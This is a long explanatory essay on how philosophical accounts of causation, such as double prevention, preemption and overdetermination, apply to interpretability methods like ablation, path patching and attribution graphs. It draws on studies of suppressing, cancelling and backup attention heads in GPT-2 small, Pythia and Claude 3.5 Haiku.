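Dowe concedes that the distinction between causes and quasi-causes makes little practical difference. Quasi-causes can serve as means to an end, as evidence and as explanations, just as causes can, and often we can't tell which one we are dealing with. He says the distinction matters only in metaphysics.

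In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) thinks that double prevention is causation only if the preventer has already started preventing. In the gun, the sear may have held the spring back for an hour before someone pulls the trigger. Skow calls this "interrupting" double prevention and counts it as causation. The enemy pilot never hindered Suzy, so Billy's shot is "blocking" double prevention, which Skow doesn't count.

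Pushing away one of two pillars that lean on each other is another interruption, because that pillar was already holding up the other. Stopping a process counts as interruption only if the process was already preventing the effect. In an American court case, a judge named Tally sent a telegram telling an operator not to deliver a warning to a man whose enemies were on their way to kill him. The warning was already under way, but it hadn't yet held the killers back, so Skow classifies the case as blocking.

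Skow argues that Hall's conflicts arise only for blocking. Something holding a process back has to be in contact with it, so there is no gap in space. Removing a threat, such as the one the alarm clock creates, before it takes effect is always blocking. As for absences, the sear's ceasing to push is a change, and Skow counts changes as real events. He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that interruption is causation, since defeating some arguments against a claim doesn't prove it.

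He also points out that the usual diagram misrepresents the gun. In the diagram, f never fires, so it never inhibits g. A correct diagram would need an earlier stage in which f fires and g is silent.

| Account | Does c cause g in the diagram? | Does the trigger cause the shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, dependence | Yes | Yes |
| Hall, production | No | No, if the description includes the sear |
| Schaffer | Yes | Yes |
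| Dowe | Only quasi-causation | Only quasi-causation |
| Skow | No (blocking) | Yes (interrupting) |

### What a silent unit transmits

The argument against calling A a cause of E is that one unit in a network helps to produce another's activation only by transmitting something along a path between them. The only path from A to E goes through D, which is inactive and contributes nothing. On this view, A therefore transmits nothing to E and does not help to produce its activation.

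Changing D's constant shows how this differs from dependence. If the constant is −1 instead of 1, then D = ReLU(−1 − 2A), which is 0 whenever A is 0 or more, so E is 1 for all those values of A. At A = 1, both networks have the same activations (A = 1, D = 0, E = 1), and their attribution graphs would look the same. But ablating A switches E off in the original network and leaves E unchanged in the altered one. D's constant plays the part of the orders from the enemy's base, because it determines whether there was a threat to remove. So attribution graphs record something close to production, while ablation measures dependence.

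The weak point in the argument is the word "transmits". In Dowe's theory, a cause transmits a conserved quantity to its effect. Mueller asks what that quantity could be in a transformer, and researchers have not identified one.

Activations aren't conserved the way momentum is. If a unit has an activation of 4 and three later units read it with a weight of 1, each gains 4 and the first unit keeps its 4. Whatever a head writes to the residual stream stays in the sum, which seems closer to conservation, but later components can still read it without using it up. Layer-wise relevance propagation does conserve a total from layer to layer, but that total is the output score, which the researcher divides among the units afterwards, and the network doesn't pass it forward.

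A transfer theory has nothing to apply to among the activations. The hardware does have conserved quantities, but applying the theory there wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because it would connect A to E in both. A chip doing ordinary matrix multiplication stores D's 0, reads it and multiplies it by −1, just as it would a 5. So there is a physical process from A to E whether D's constant is 1 or −1, even though A makes no difference to E when the constant is −1.

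Hall's version of production requires a distinction between events and absences, though not a conserved quantity. In a sigmoid unit, that distinction can be a matter of labelling, because swapping "on" and "off" need not change what the network computes. In a ReLU unit, 0 is special, but a researcher can still measure D's contribution from a different baseline. D's being off raises E by 1 compared with a run in which D = 1, but adds nothing compared with a run in which D is also off.

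Ordinary causal claims depend on comparisons too. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) asks whether Susan's stealing a bicycle caused her arrest. The theft caused the arrest compared with buying the bicycle, but not compared with stealing skis. He thinks there is no further fact about whether the theft "really" caused the arrest.

Hall's argument that no event can produce an absence assumes that a world in which nothing happens stays that way. This assumption fails in a network with positive constants, where D's constant turns it on when A is off. By Hall's own calculation, A could then produce D's inactivity, although it still wouldn't produce E.

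Production also depends on how finely we describe the network. Suppose two inputs P and Q are each 0 or 1, and let M = ReLU(P − Q) and Z = ReLU(P − M). Z is 1 only when P and Q are both 1. In that case Q only keeps M off, so it doesn't help to produce Z. But if we treat M and Z as a single unit, that unit does the same job for these inputs as ReLU(P + Q − 1), which Q excites directly. Hall discusses a neuron diagram of this kind and concludes that Q's counterpart is a producer at the coarser level of description but not at the finer one. A researcher who regroups neurons into larger units can therefore turn a double prevention into production without changing the model.

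Under Skow's division, oddly, silencing a unit within a single pass of a feedforward network is always blocking, which Skow wouldn't count as causation. The network computes each unit only once per pass, so D can't have been suppressing E before A silenced D. The same goes when one layer writes a signal to the residual stream and another cancels it before any unit has read it, much as the judge stopped the warning before delivery.

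A language model runs a new pass for each token it writes, so D could be on for one token and off for the next because A has turned on. That looks more like interruption. But if nothing else carries over from the earlier pass, the second pass has the same activations as it would if D had never been on, and it responds to ablation in the same way. The distinction may fit guns and pillars, but here it depends on a history that makes no difference to the output.

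Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement. *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, by Barack, Miller and colleagues, considers an animal that has learned to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would say that the amygdala, a brain region central to fearful memories, causes the fearful behaviour and that the ear doesn't, although the behaviour depends on both. The paper uses Hall's terms, production and dependence, for these two senses of causing. Looking for producers narrows the search for treatments, but some treatments work by a route that plays no part in production. Silencing an inhibitory neuron to release another neuron from inhibition would be one such route.

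In the brain, inhibition is a physical process. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, find that neuroscientists who use "mechanism" in a narrow, physical sense describe parts as blocking as well as activating one another. The dispute is only about the next step, from the silenced neuron to the one it no longer inhibits. If the silenced neuron had been firing steadily, Skow would count that step as causation too.

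### Which answers change what researchers do

Much of this disagreement is about the word "cause". Hitchcock lists double prevention among the cases where philosophers agree on the underlying facts and differ only over whether to call the result causation. He thinks they should stop looking for *the* causal relation and study the several relations that exist. That seems right for the network of A, D and E. Everyone can accept that ablating A switches E off, that D contributes 0, and that turning D on would switch E off. The experimental results are the same whether we call A a cause, a quasi-cause or something E depends on.

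An explanation of E that leaves out A and D can lead to a false prediction. Someone who lists only the producers of E will list its constant and may wrongly conclude that E would stay on without A. A circuit meant to predict the results of ablation has to include the units that silence others and the units they silence, whether or not the researcher thinks absences can be causes.

The distinction also helps researchers choose a method. Hall notes that "Why did it happen?" can mean "What led up to it?" or "Why did it happen even though something was ready to prevent it?" An attribution graph helps answer the first question. To answer the second, such as why the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't stop the model from answering, researchers need to compare prompts or intervene on the model.

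Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour need to know about dependence. Hall makes this point about decisions in general. A weak player who wants his team to win should stay on the bench if the team is sure to win without him, even though he could help to produce the victory only by playing. Production matters when it is part of the goal. For example, a developer who wants a model to work out sums rather than recall memorised answers would care which components produced the answer. But to choose a change that achieves this, the developer still has to know what would happen after each possible change.

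## Suppressing and cancelling components found in language models

Most of the suppressing units described so far had weights chosen by hand. Trained language models also contain suppressing units, and researchers found the best-known examples by studying how a small model chooses between two names.

### Choosing between two names

OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to prefer the name that appears only once. It did so in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the correct name's logit was higher than the repeated name's by an average of 3.56.

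To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which is activation patching along a single route. They took a head's activation from a second sentence, in which three random names replaced the originals, and let it affect only one destination in the original run, such as the logits or another head's input. They kept the other heads along the way at their original values. Patching the route to the logits measures the head's direct effect on them.

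Three heads in layers 9 and 10 contributed most to the right answer. At the end of the sentence they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. The researchers called them name movers. They next had to explain why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John".

### How S-inhibition heads shift attention

An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing two vectors: a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the answer by changing the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". They work as follows:

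1. At the second "John", earlier heads write a signal that the name is a repeat, including where it first appeared.
2. At the end of the sentence, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this signal into the residual stream.
3. The name movers compute their queries from that stream, and the signal lowers the scores of the positions containing "John".
4. Softmax shifts the lost weight to other positions, mainly "Mary", and the name movers copy "Mary".

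This is scaling, because the vector at the first "John" is unchanged but the name movers multiply it by a smaller weight. Patching the route from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries moved attention back towards the first "John".

One part of the signal gives the position to avoid and the other gives the name to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, so that each part could be correct or point to the wrong name. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

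| Name signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These figures are close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where a correct signal counts as 1, an inverted one as −1 and an unrelated name as 0. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. Inverting both signals makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it used to prefer "Mary".

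The patches in the table replaced the heads' whole output, so the figures include any effects these heads have by routes other than attention. The path-patching result is better evidence that they act through attention. Calling this "inhibition" is partly a choice of words, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Lowering the scores for "John" therefore has the same effect as raising all the others by the same amount.

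The researchers also didn't work out what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. This matters when both names appear twice. When they added a sentence in which Mary had a good day, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The researchers thought of this test because they knew the circuit, although they admit that someone could have found such sentences without it.

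### Two heads that lower the right answer

Path patching also identified two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11), where patching either one raised the logit difference by a large amount. They attend to names much as the name movers do, but they write the opposite vector, so they lower the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers.

This is cancellation, and it occurs in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) later found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that seven of the ten IOI heads they could test were counterweights of this sort before any ablation.

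Wang and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads, including the negative name movers and some backup name movers, and its average logit difference was 0.46 away from the whole model's. A simpler circuit without the negative or backup heads came within 0.1, so matching the model's output is a poor test of whether a circuit includes suppressing components.

Path patching shows that the two heads oppose the right answer on IOI sentences, but it doesn't explain why a model would contain such heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads help the model "hedge" and so avoid large penalties when it is wrong. Researchers had to look at ordinary text to find out more.

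### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main job is to stop the model from repeating words too readily. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the text.
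2. Head 10.7's query reflects that prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Head 10.7 lowers the score of the word that earlier heads are copying, whether or not that word is correct. In an IOI sentence, the copied word is "Mary", which is the right answer. The head appears to suppress right answers only because the task consists of sentences in which copying gives the right answer.

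The head's attention weight controls how much the head subtracts, so it subtracts more when the earlier prediction is stronger. It subtracts less if someone removes the heads that made the prediction.

To test each step, McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of next-word predictions where ablating the head did the most harm, which account for about half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these, the model was already predicting a word from the text, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

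They then examined the weights directly. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting only one token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it was the predicted token.

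Finally, they removed everything the head does *except* copy suppression. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and replaced the contributions of the rest with averages. They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

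share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved and is 0 if they haven't moved. The share was 76.9%.

The share falls from 76.9% to 45% when it is measured by the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error) instead of by divergence. The same procedure also explained more than half of the effect of many other heads, so some of the 76.9% probably reflects a lenient test.

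Step 2 is the least certain. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the strength of the model's prediction for each word, they recovered just 25% of its effect. Including related words (such as "prison" for "prisons") and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. We therefore know more about what the head writes than about what makes it attend, and the researchers say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly it will act.

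### Known names and the "can't answer" features

The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which attribution graphs can miss, are a case closer to silencing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that features responding to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant excite them, so the model declines by default. "Unknown name" features, which seem to be on by default for any name, excite them further.

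When a user asks which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an invented person, features for naming a sport are active, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them and the model outputs an apology. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. Some of the inhibited features switch off completely, others weaken, and the model answers "Basketball".

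This is double prevention in a large model. The known-answer features correspond to A in the network of A, D and E, the "can't answer" features to D, and the default excitation to the constant that would otherwise turn D on. Unlike in that network, other features also promote the answer, much as Suzy was already flying towards the target before Billy fired.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the features down on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

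The same circuit may explain some false answers. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

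These interventions show that the features *can* control whether the model answers. They are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute at their normal strength, because the researchers had to push them far beyond their usual activations to get interesting effects. Turning on the "unknown name" features also did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

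The features also belong to the transcoder, not to the model itself. The researchers' intervention method guaranteed that some of the effects they measured on other features would agree with the attribution graph, so they put more weight on changes in the model's actual answers. Those changes support the claim that known-answer features stop the model from declining to answer, but they can't show that the model's own neurons switch off in the same way.

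### Writers and cancellers

The negative name movers rarely change the answer in an IOI sentence, because the model still favours the right name. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, by Han-yu Wang (2026), who wasn't involved in the IOI study, describes suppression that does make a model get answers wrong. The paper concerns the heads from which researchers build function vectors. A function vector is an average of head outputs that makes a model carry out a task when added to the model's activations. For instance, one built from antonym examples can make a model produce antonyms without being shown any in the prompt.

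Wang tested three models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. If the hidden rule is "A when the sum is above 7", 3 and 5 get an A, 1 and 2 get a B, and the model should label 6 and 3 with an A. The rules came from two families, which made six combinations of model and task.

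In each combination, Wang picked heads that seemed to respond to the example labels and patched each one's direct path to the output. Heads that supported the right label were "writers", and those that opposed it were "cancellers". Wang then kept these groups unchanged and ablated them on 500 new prompts. The table gives the results for the smallest model on the first family of rules, where the intact model was right 54.6% of the time.

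| Heads removed | Change in logit difference, zero ablation | Change in logit difference, mean ablation | Accuracy, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | −0.25 | −0.34 | 49.4% |
| Cancellers | +0.29 | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.00 | −0.17 | 57.6% |

The two groups of heads have sizeable effects that offset each other, so zero-ablating both barely changes the average logit difference. Someone who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that the heads do nothing. Accuracy still rises by three percentage points, because the effects balance on average but not on every prompt. Mean-ablating both groups instead lowers the logit difference by 0.17, so how well the effects balance also depends on what replaces the heads' outputs.

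Zero-ablating the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. This is good evidence that they were suppressing correct answers, but the intact models could barely do the task, choosing the right label out of two only 55–61% of the time.

The operation is cancellation, although it may differ from copy suppression, in which head 10.7 responds to what earlier heads predict. If the cancellers responded to the writers in the same way, removing the writers would also weaken the cancellers, and the effects of removing each group separately would add up to more than the effect of removing both together. With zero ablation, the sum and the joint effect never differ by more than 0.09, which suggests that the two groups contribute largely independently. With mean ablation, the sum is up to 0.17 higher than the joint effect, so some of the cancellation may depend on the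 writers.

A canceller isn't simply biased towards one label either. In each combination, Wang took the canceller with the most negative direct contribution and shuffled the content it read from different positions, without changing its attention weights. This removed 52–83% of that contribution.

The heads' roles also change with the task. In the smallest model, ablating the heads that acted as cancellers on the first rule family lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56 on antonyms, so they had been helping there. On questions about capital cities, the same group still opposed the right answer. "Canceller" therefore describes what a head does on a particular task rather than a permanent property of the head.

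### Copying comes first in training

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied when suppression appears during training. They gave the IOI task to copies of three Pythia models (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters) saved at different points in training.

Early in training, all three models temporarily preferred the wrong name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the smallest model chose correctly on 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% it would get by guessing. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving the whole time. Nine other training runs of models the same size had the same dip.

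At the low point, Dahiya and Blondin identified a set of heads that made the error worse. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences with no repeated name, which raised the logit difference by 0.29 to 0.80 across the three models. They then substituted the other name only in the heads' input at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' contribution changed to match the substituted name, so these heads were copying a name from the text.

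Next they found the head that did most to lower the repeated name at the end of training, and traced it back. In the smallest model, it developed as follows:

| | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | 0.009 | 0.849 | 0.934 |
| Direct contribution to that name's logit | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

At the low point, the model was already copying, but the head that would later suppress the copied name was barely active. To test whether this explained the errors, the researchers transplanted the head's final parameters into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85. This rise was 35% of the improvement the model achieved by the end of training. In the other two models, the figures were 68% and 41%.

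The transplant is strong evidence that the missing suppression contributed to the dip, although in two of the three models more than half of the improvement came from elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how the suppression works. The negative contributions in the table suggest cancellation, but they are only measurements. The transplant also let every later component respond, so some of its effect could have come from changing where later heads attend, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small.

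Two separately trained GPT-2 models developed in the same order. At step 1,500, replacing the head that would eventually suppress the repeated name had almost no effect, but by the end of training, replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. Dahiya and Blondin found a related reversal in OLMo-1B but don't claim that it uses the same circuit.

### Why training might produce opposing components

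Calibration may explain why one part of a model raises a logit and another lowers it again. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. During training, a language model's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next.

Suppose that only two words are possible and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99, but that word is right only 90% of the time. The average penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.47. A head that subtracts 2.4 from the logit difference lowers the probability to 0.9, and the average penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33. The head makes the prediction slightly worse when the more probable word is right and much better when it is wrong, so a researcher who studied only the cases where that word was right would conclude that the head is harmful.

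McDougall and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 small. Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident and spreads its probability over more words, while most other heads do the opposite. The head harms almost as many predictions as it helps, though it is useful on average. But they point out that better calibration could be a side effect of some other purpose.

That purpose might be to correct crude copying. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so a model can improve quickly by learning to repeat words, and later learn when not to. The order that Dahiya and Blondin observed fits this explanation. So does the finding that head 10.7 mostly doesn't suppress function words, since one appearance of "of" does little to help predict whether it will come next. McDougall and colleagues note, though, that this finding also fits the calibration explanation, because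 GPT-2 small may be less confident when it predicts function words.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. As Dahiya and Blondin say, suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may produce this order for some other reason. To find out, someone would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes too.

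A more technical suggestion is that negative heads might counteract each token's tendency to predict itself, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final stream into logits. This can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. It was weaker there, so sharing the matrix may still contribute.

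Calibration and copying don't obviously explain the cancellers in Wang's experiments, since removing them improved accuracy. But language models are trained to predict a huge range of text, and labelling pairs of digits by a hidden rule is at most a tiny part of it. Training could therefore preserve heads that help with antonyms even if they reduce accuracy on an artificial task. Wang's results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

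The "can't answer" features have a more direct explanation in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which the model learns to act as an assistant and to admit when it doesn't know something. Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", because in ordinary text the most likely continuation is the name of some sport. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning is why it declines to answer in chat. Declining by default, unless the model recognises the name, would produce this behaviour. The researchers didn't compare the circuit before and after fine-tuning, so their account of how it arose is a plausible inference.

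## Backups and redundant causes

The three name movers in GPT-2 small write the correct name to the output on IOI sentences. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who judged the name movers by the damage from removing them would badly underestimate them and might not notice the backups.

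### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller compares such cases with a story he takes from Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, so Billy's flies through the empty space. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on her throw, even though her rock caused it. This is an example of preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect and keeps a backup from doing so.

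Now suppose both rocks hit at the same moment, each hard enough to break the bottle. This is called overdetermination. The bottle would still break if either throw were removed, but not if both were. So by the test of removing one thing at a time, neither rock broke the bottle, a conclusion Mueller calls uncomfortable.

Two units are enough to build a network with preemption:

- R = ReLU(1 − 2A)
- E = A + R

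When A = 1, the preactivation of R is −1, so R is 0 and E gets its whole activation of 1 from A. Ablating A by setting it to 0 switches R on, so E is still 1. Ablating only R also leaves E at 1, because R was already 0. E drops to 0 only when both are ablated.

For overdetermination, let E = min(1, A₁ + A₂), with both units at 1. The sum is 2, but E can't rise above 1, so removing either unit alone doesn't change E. The table compares several tests on the two networks. For mean ablation, suppose A, A₁ and A₂ are each 1 on three-quarters of a sample and 0 on the rest, so R averages 0.25.

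| Test | A | R | A₁ or A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in E under zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in E under mean ablation | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Direct effect of zero ablation | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change under zero ablation, with the other unit already at 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination. Holding R at 0 while removing A prevents the backup from responding, so the direct effect measures A's full contribution. The gradient also detects A, because a small reduction in A doesn't activate R. This reverses the result in the network of A, D and E, where ablation detected A and the gradient did not. Mean ablation detects A too, because lowering A to 0.75 reduces E without activating the backup. None of these tests works for A₁ and A₂, which are both fully active and have no unit between them and E to hold fixed.

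Ablating A has no effect in this network, so ordinary ablation misses the preempting cause as well as the backup. Mueller says it misses only the backup, which is usually true of real models because their backups are incomplete. If R had 0.7 times its present activation, removing A would lower E from 1 to 0.7. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a study that found compensation of about this size and point out that the remaining 30% of the effect is usually large enough to see.

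### Breaking a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching corrupted activations into the clean run "noising" and patching clean activations into the corrupted run "denoising". Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and the two can give opposite results.

Take two units that are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. They can feed E in three ways:

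| How the units combine | Noise one unit | Denoise one unit |
|---|---|---|
| AND: E = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1) | E falls from 1 to 0 | E stays at 0 |
| OR: E = min(1, A₁ + A₂) | E stays at 1 | E rises from 0 to 1 |
| Sum: E = A₁ + A₂ | E falls from 2 to 1 | E rises from 0 to 1 |

When E requires both units (an AND), breaking either one stops E, so noising identifies both units. When one unit is enough (an OR), restoring either one brings E back, so denoising identifies both. The two cases are symmetric because "not (A₁ and A₂)" means the same as "not A₁ or not A₂". If a researcher swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted" and tried to explain why E is off, each AND would become an OR.

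Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that activates only when both words are present raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies both words, as well as the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring either word alone isn't enough, while the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

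They suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates too. This reasonably describes what would be enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't imply that denoising finds a backup that is completely off. Suppose that A and R both depend on an input x, with A = x and R = ReLU(x − 2A), and that x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises E from 0 to 1, but restoring R does nothing because R is 0 in both runs. Denoising therefore misses R, and noising misses both units.

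Mueller recommends extending patching in both directions by also injecting high activations into inactive units. Setting R to 1 in the clean run raises E to 2, so this test would detect R. It would also detect a unit that is connected to E but never switches on for any input. Injection alone therefore can't show that a unit is a backup, because a backup must also switch on when the main cause fails.

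Automated searches for circuits have the same problem. Many use noising to test the connections between components one at a time, and permanently remove any that seem not to matter. Given an OR of A₁ and A₂, such a search removes whichever it tests first, because the second is enough on its own, and then keeps the second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that circuits for the same task varied considerably from run to run for this sort of reason. Searches that estimate each effect from a gradient miss both halves of the OR every time, which makes their results more consistent.

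Chen and colleagues therefore searched with both noising and denoising, and sorted the connections by which search found them. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the OR connections into a component almost always came from heads with the same function. For example, several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. AND connections tended to come from heads with different functions.

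This is evidence that a trained language model contains OR redundancy, but the labels for the connections are approximate. Chen and colleagues had to assume that the noising and denoising circuits should be the same size, and if one is much larger, some additive connections are mislabelled. They also confirmed that removing a single OR connection has little effect, though this partly follows from how they chose the OR connections.

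### How much single ablations miss

Simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life, which is one reason the two rocks seem contrived. Mueller argues that they are more common in neural networks. A layer with a thousand neurons supplies a thousand simultaneous causes to the next layer, and some of them probably do similar things. Researchers can also prune a trained model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests that parts of the original were redundant.

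He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both exciting a third that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts, the first two may always be active together. If either is enough to bring the third close to its maximum, removing one will barely change the third neuron's activity, and a researcher who tests each in turn may conclude that neither contributes. More varied prompts would help, since some would activate only one of the two.

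Mueller argues that missing even a few components could matter, because the omissions may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds more often and give a biased picture of how the model works.

A better objection is that contributions in a network usually add up. If two heads add 3 and 2 to a logit difference, removing either one lowers the difference by that amount, so the test detects both. Mueller concedes most of this. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backup heads were a known case of preemption. He expected that components with the same effect would more often be additive than truly redundant. Heimersheim and Nanda say that most patching effects are additive when measured in logits, and Chen and colleagues found that additive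 connections contributed far more to the output than AND or OR connections did.

Mueller answers that researchers often turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no verdicts by keeping a component in the circuit only if its effect exceeds some threshold. If twenty heads each contribute 0.1 to a logit difference of 2, a threshold of 0.2 excludes all of them. That is a serious fault in a method, but it isn't overdetermination, because each head makes a measurable difference.

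Overdetermination does appear if the researcher looks only at which answer the model gives. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit difference and nothing else affects it. The model gives the right answer with both heads or with either one alone, so the *answer* is overdetermined even though the logit difference isn't. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy to search for components for a related reason. A real contributor can look unimportant because removing it doesn't change the model's answer.

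Contributions don't always add, though. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied transformers trained to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. These were algorithmic tasks, not ordinary language, so the figure is little evidence of how redundant a large language model is. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.9 for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small.

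### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

The last row of the table for the two small networks suggests a way to find backups: remove a component that is already known, then test the others again. Gong and colleagues turned this into a score, which they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and for each remaining head u

1. removes u from the intact model and measures how far the logits move;
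2. removes S, then removes u as well, and measures how far this second removal moves them;
3. subtracts the size of the first movement from the size of the second.

The score is therefore

score(u) = size(effect of removing u once S is gone) − size(effect of removing u from the intact model)

Gong and colleagues measure the size of the logit changes by their variance across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and average this variance over prompts. Adding the same number to every logit counts as no change, because it doesn't alter the probabilities.

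We can try this on the small network, with A as the primary set and the squared change in E as the size. Removing R changes E by 0 when A is present and by 1 when A is gone, so R scores 1. A unit with no connection to E scores 0, and so does a unit that matters equally in both conditions. The subtraction therefore separates units that become important when A is removed from units that were already important.

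The procedure would also find A₂ in the overdetermined network, but only if someone had already chosen A₁ as the primary set. Mueller anticipated this difficulty. With preemption, researchers can usually start from a main component they have already found, but with overdetermination, single ablations may not reveal any component to start from. Testing every combination isn't practical, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible groups. Conditional co-ablation with three primary heads needs 284 evaluations of the prompt set.

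Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can look identical in the intact model. Their example amounts to

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it isn't. A backup b and an irrelevant unit n both have an activation of 1, and n has no connection to the output. In the intact model the multiplier on b is 0, so ablating b does nothing and the gradient with respect to b is 0, exactly as for n. Once q is 0, the output depends entirely on b.

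No score computed from a unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can tell these two apart. This shows that a backup can be hidden from such scores, but not that trained backups are hidden this well. The result doesn't apply to R, which is off in the intact network but has a gradient of 1. It also doesn't limit other methods, and a researcher could still see that b is a backup by reading the equation.

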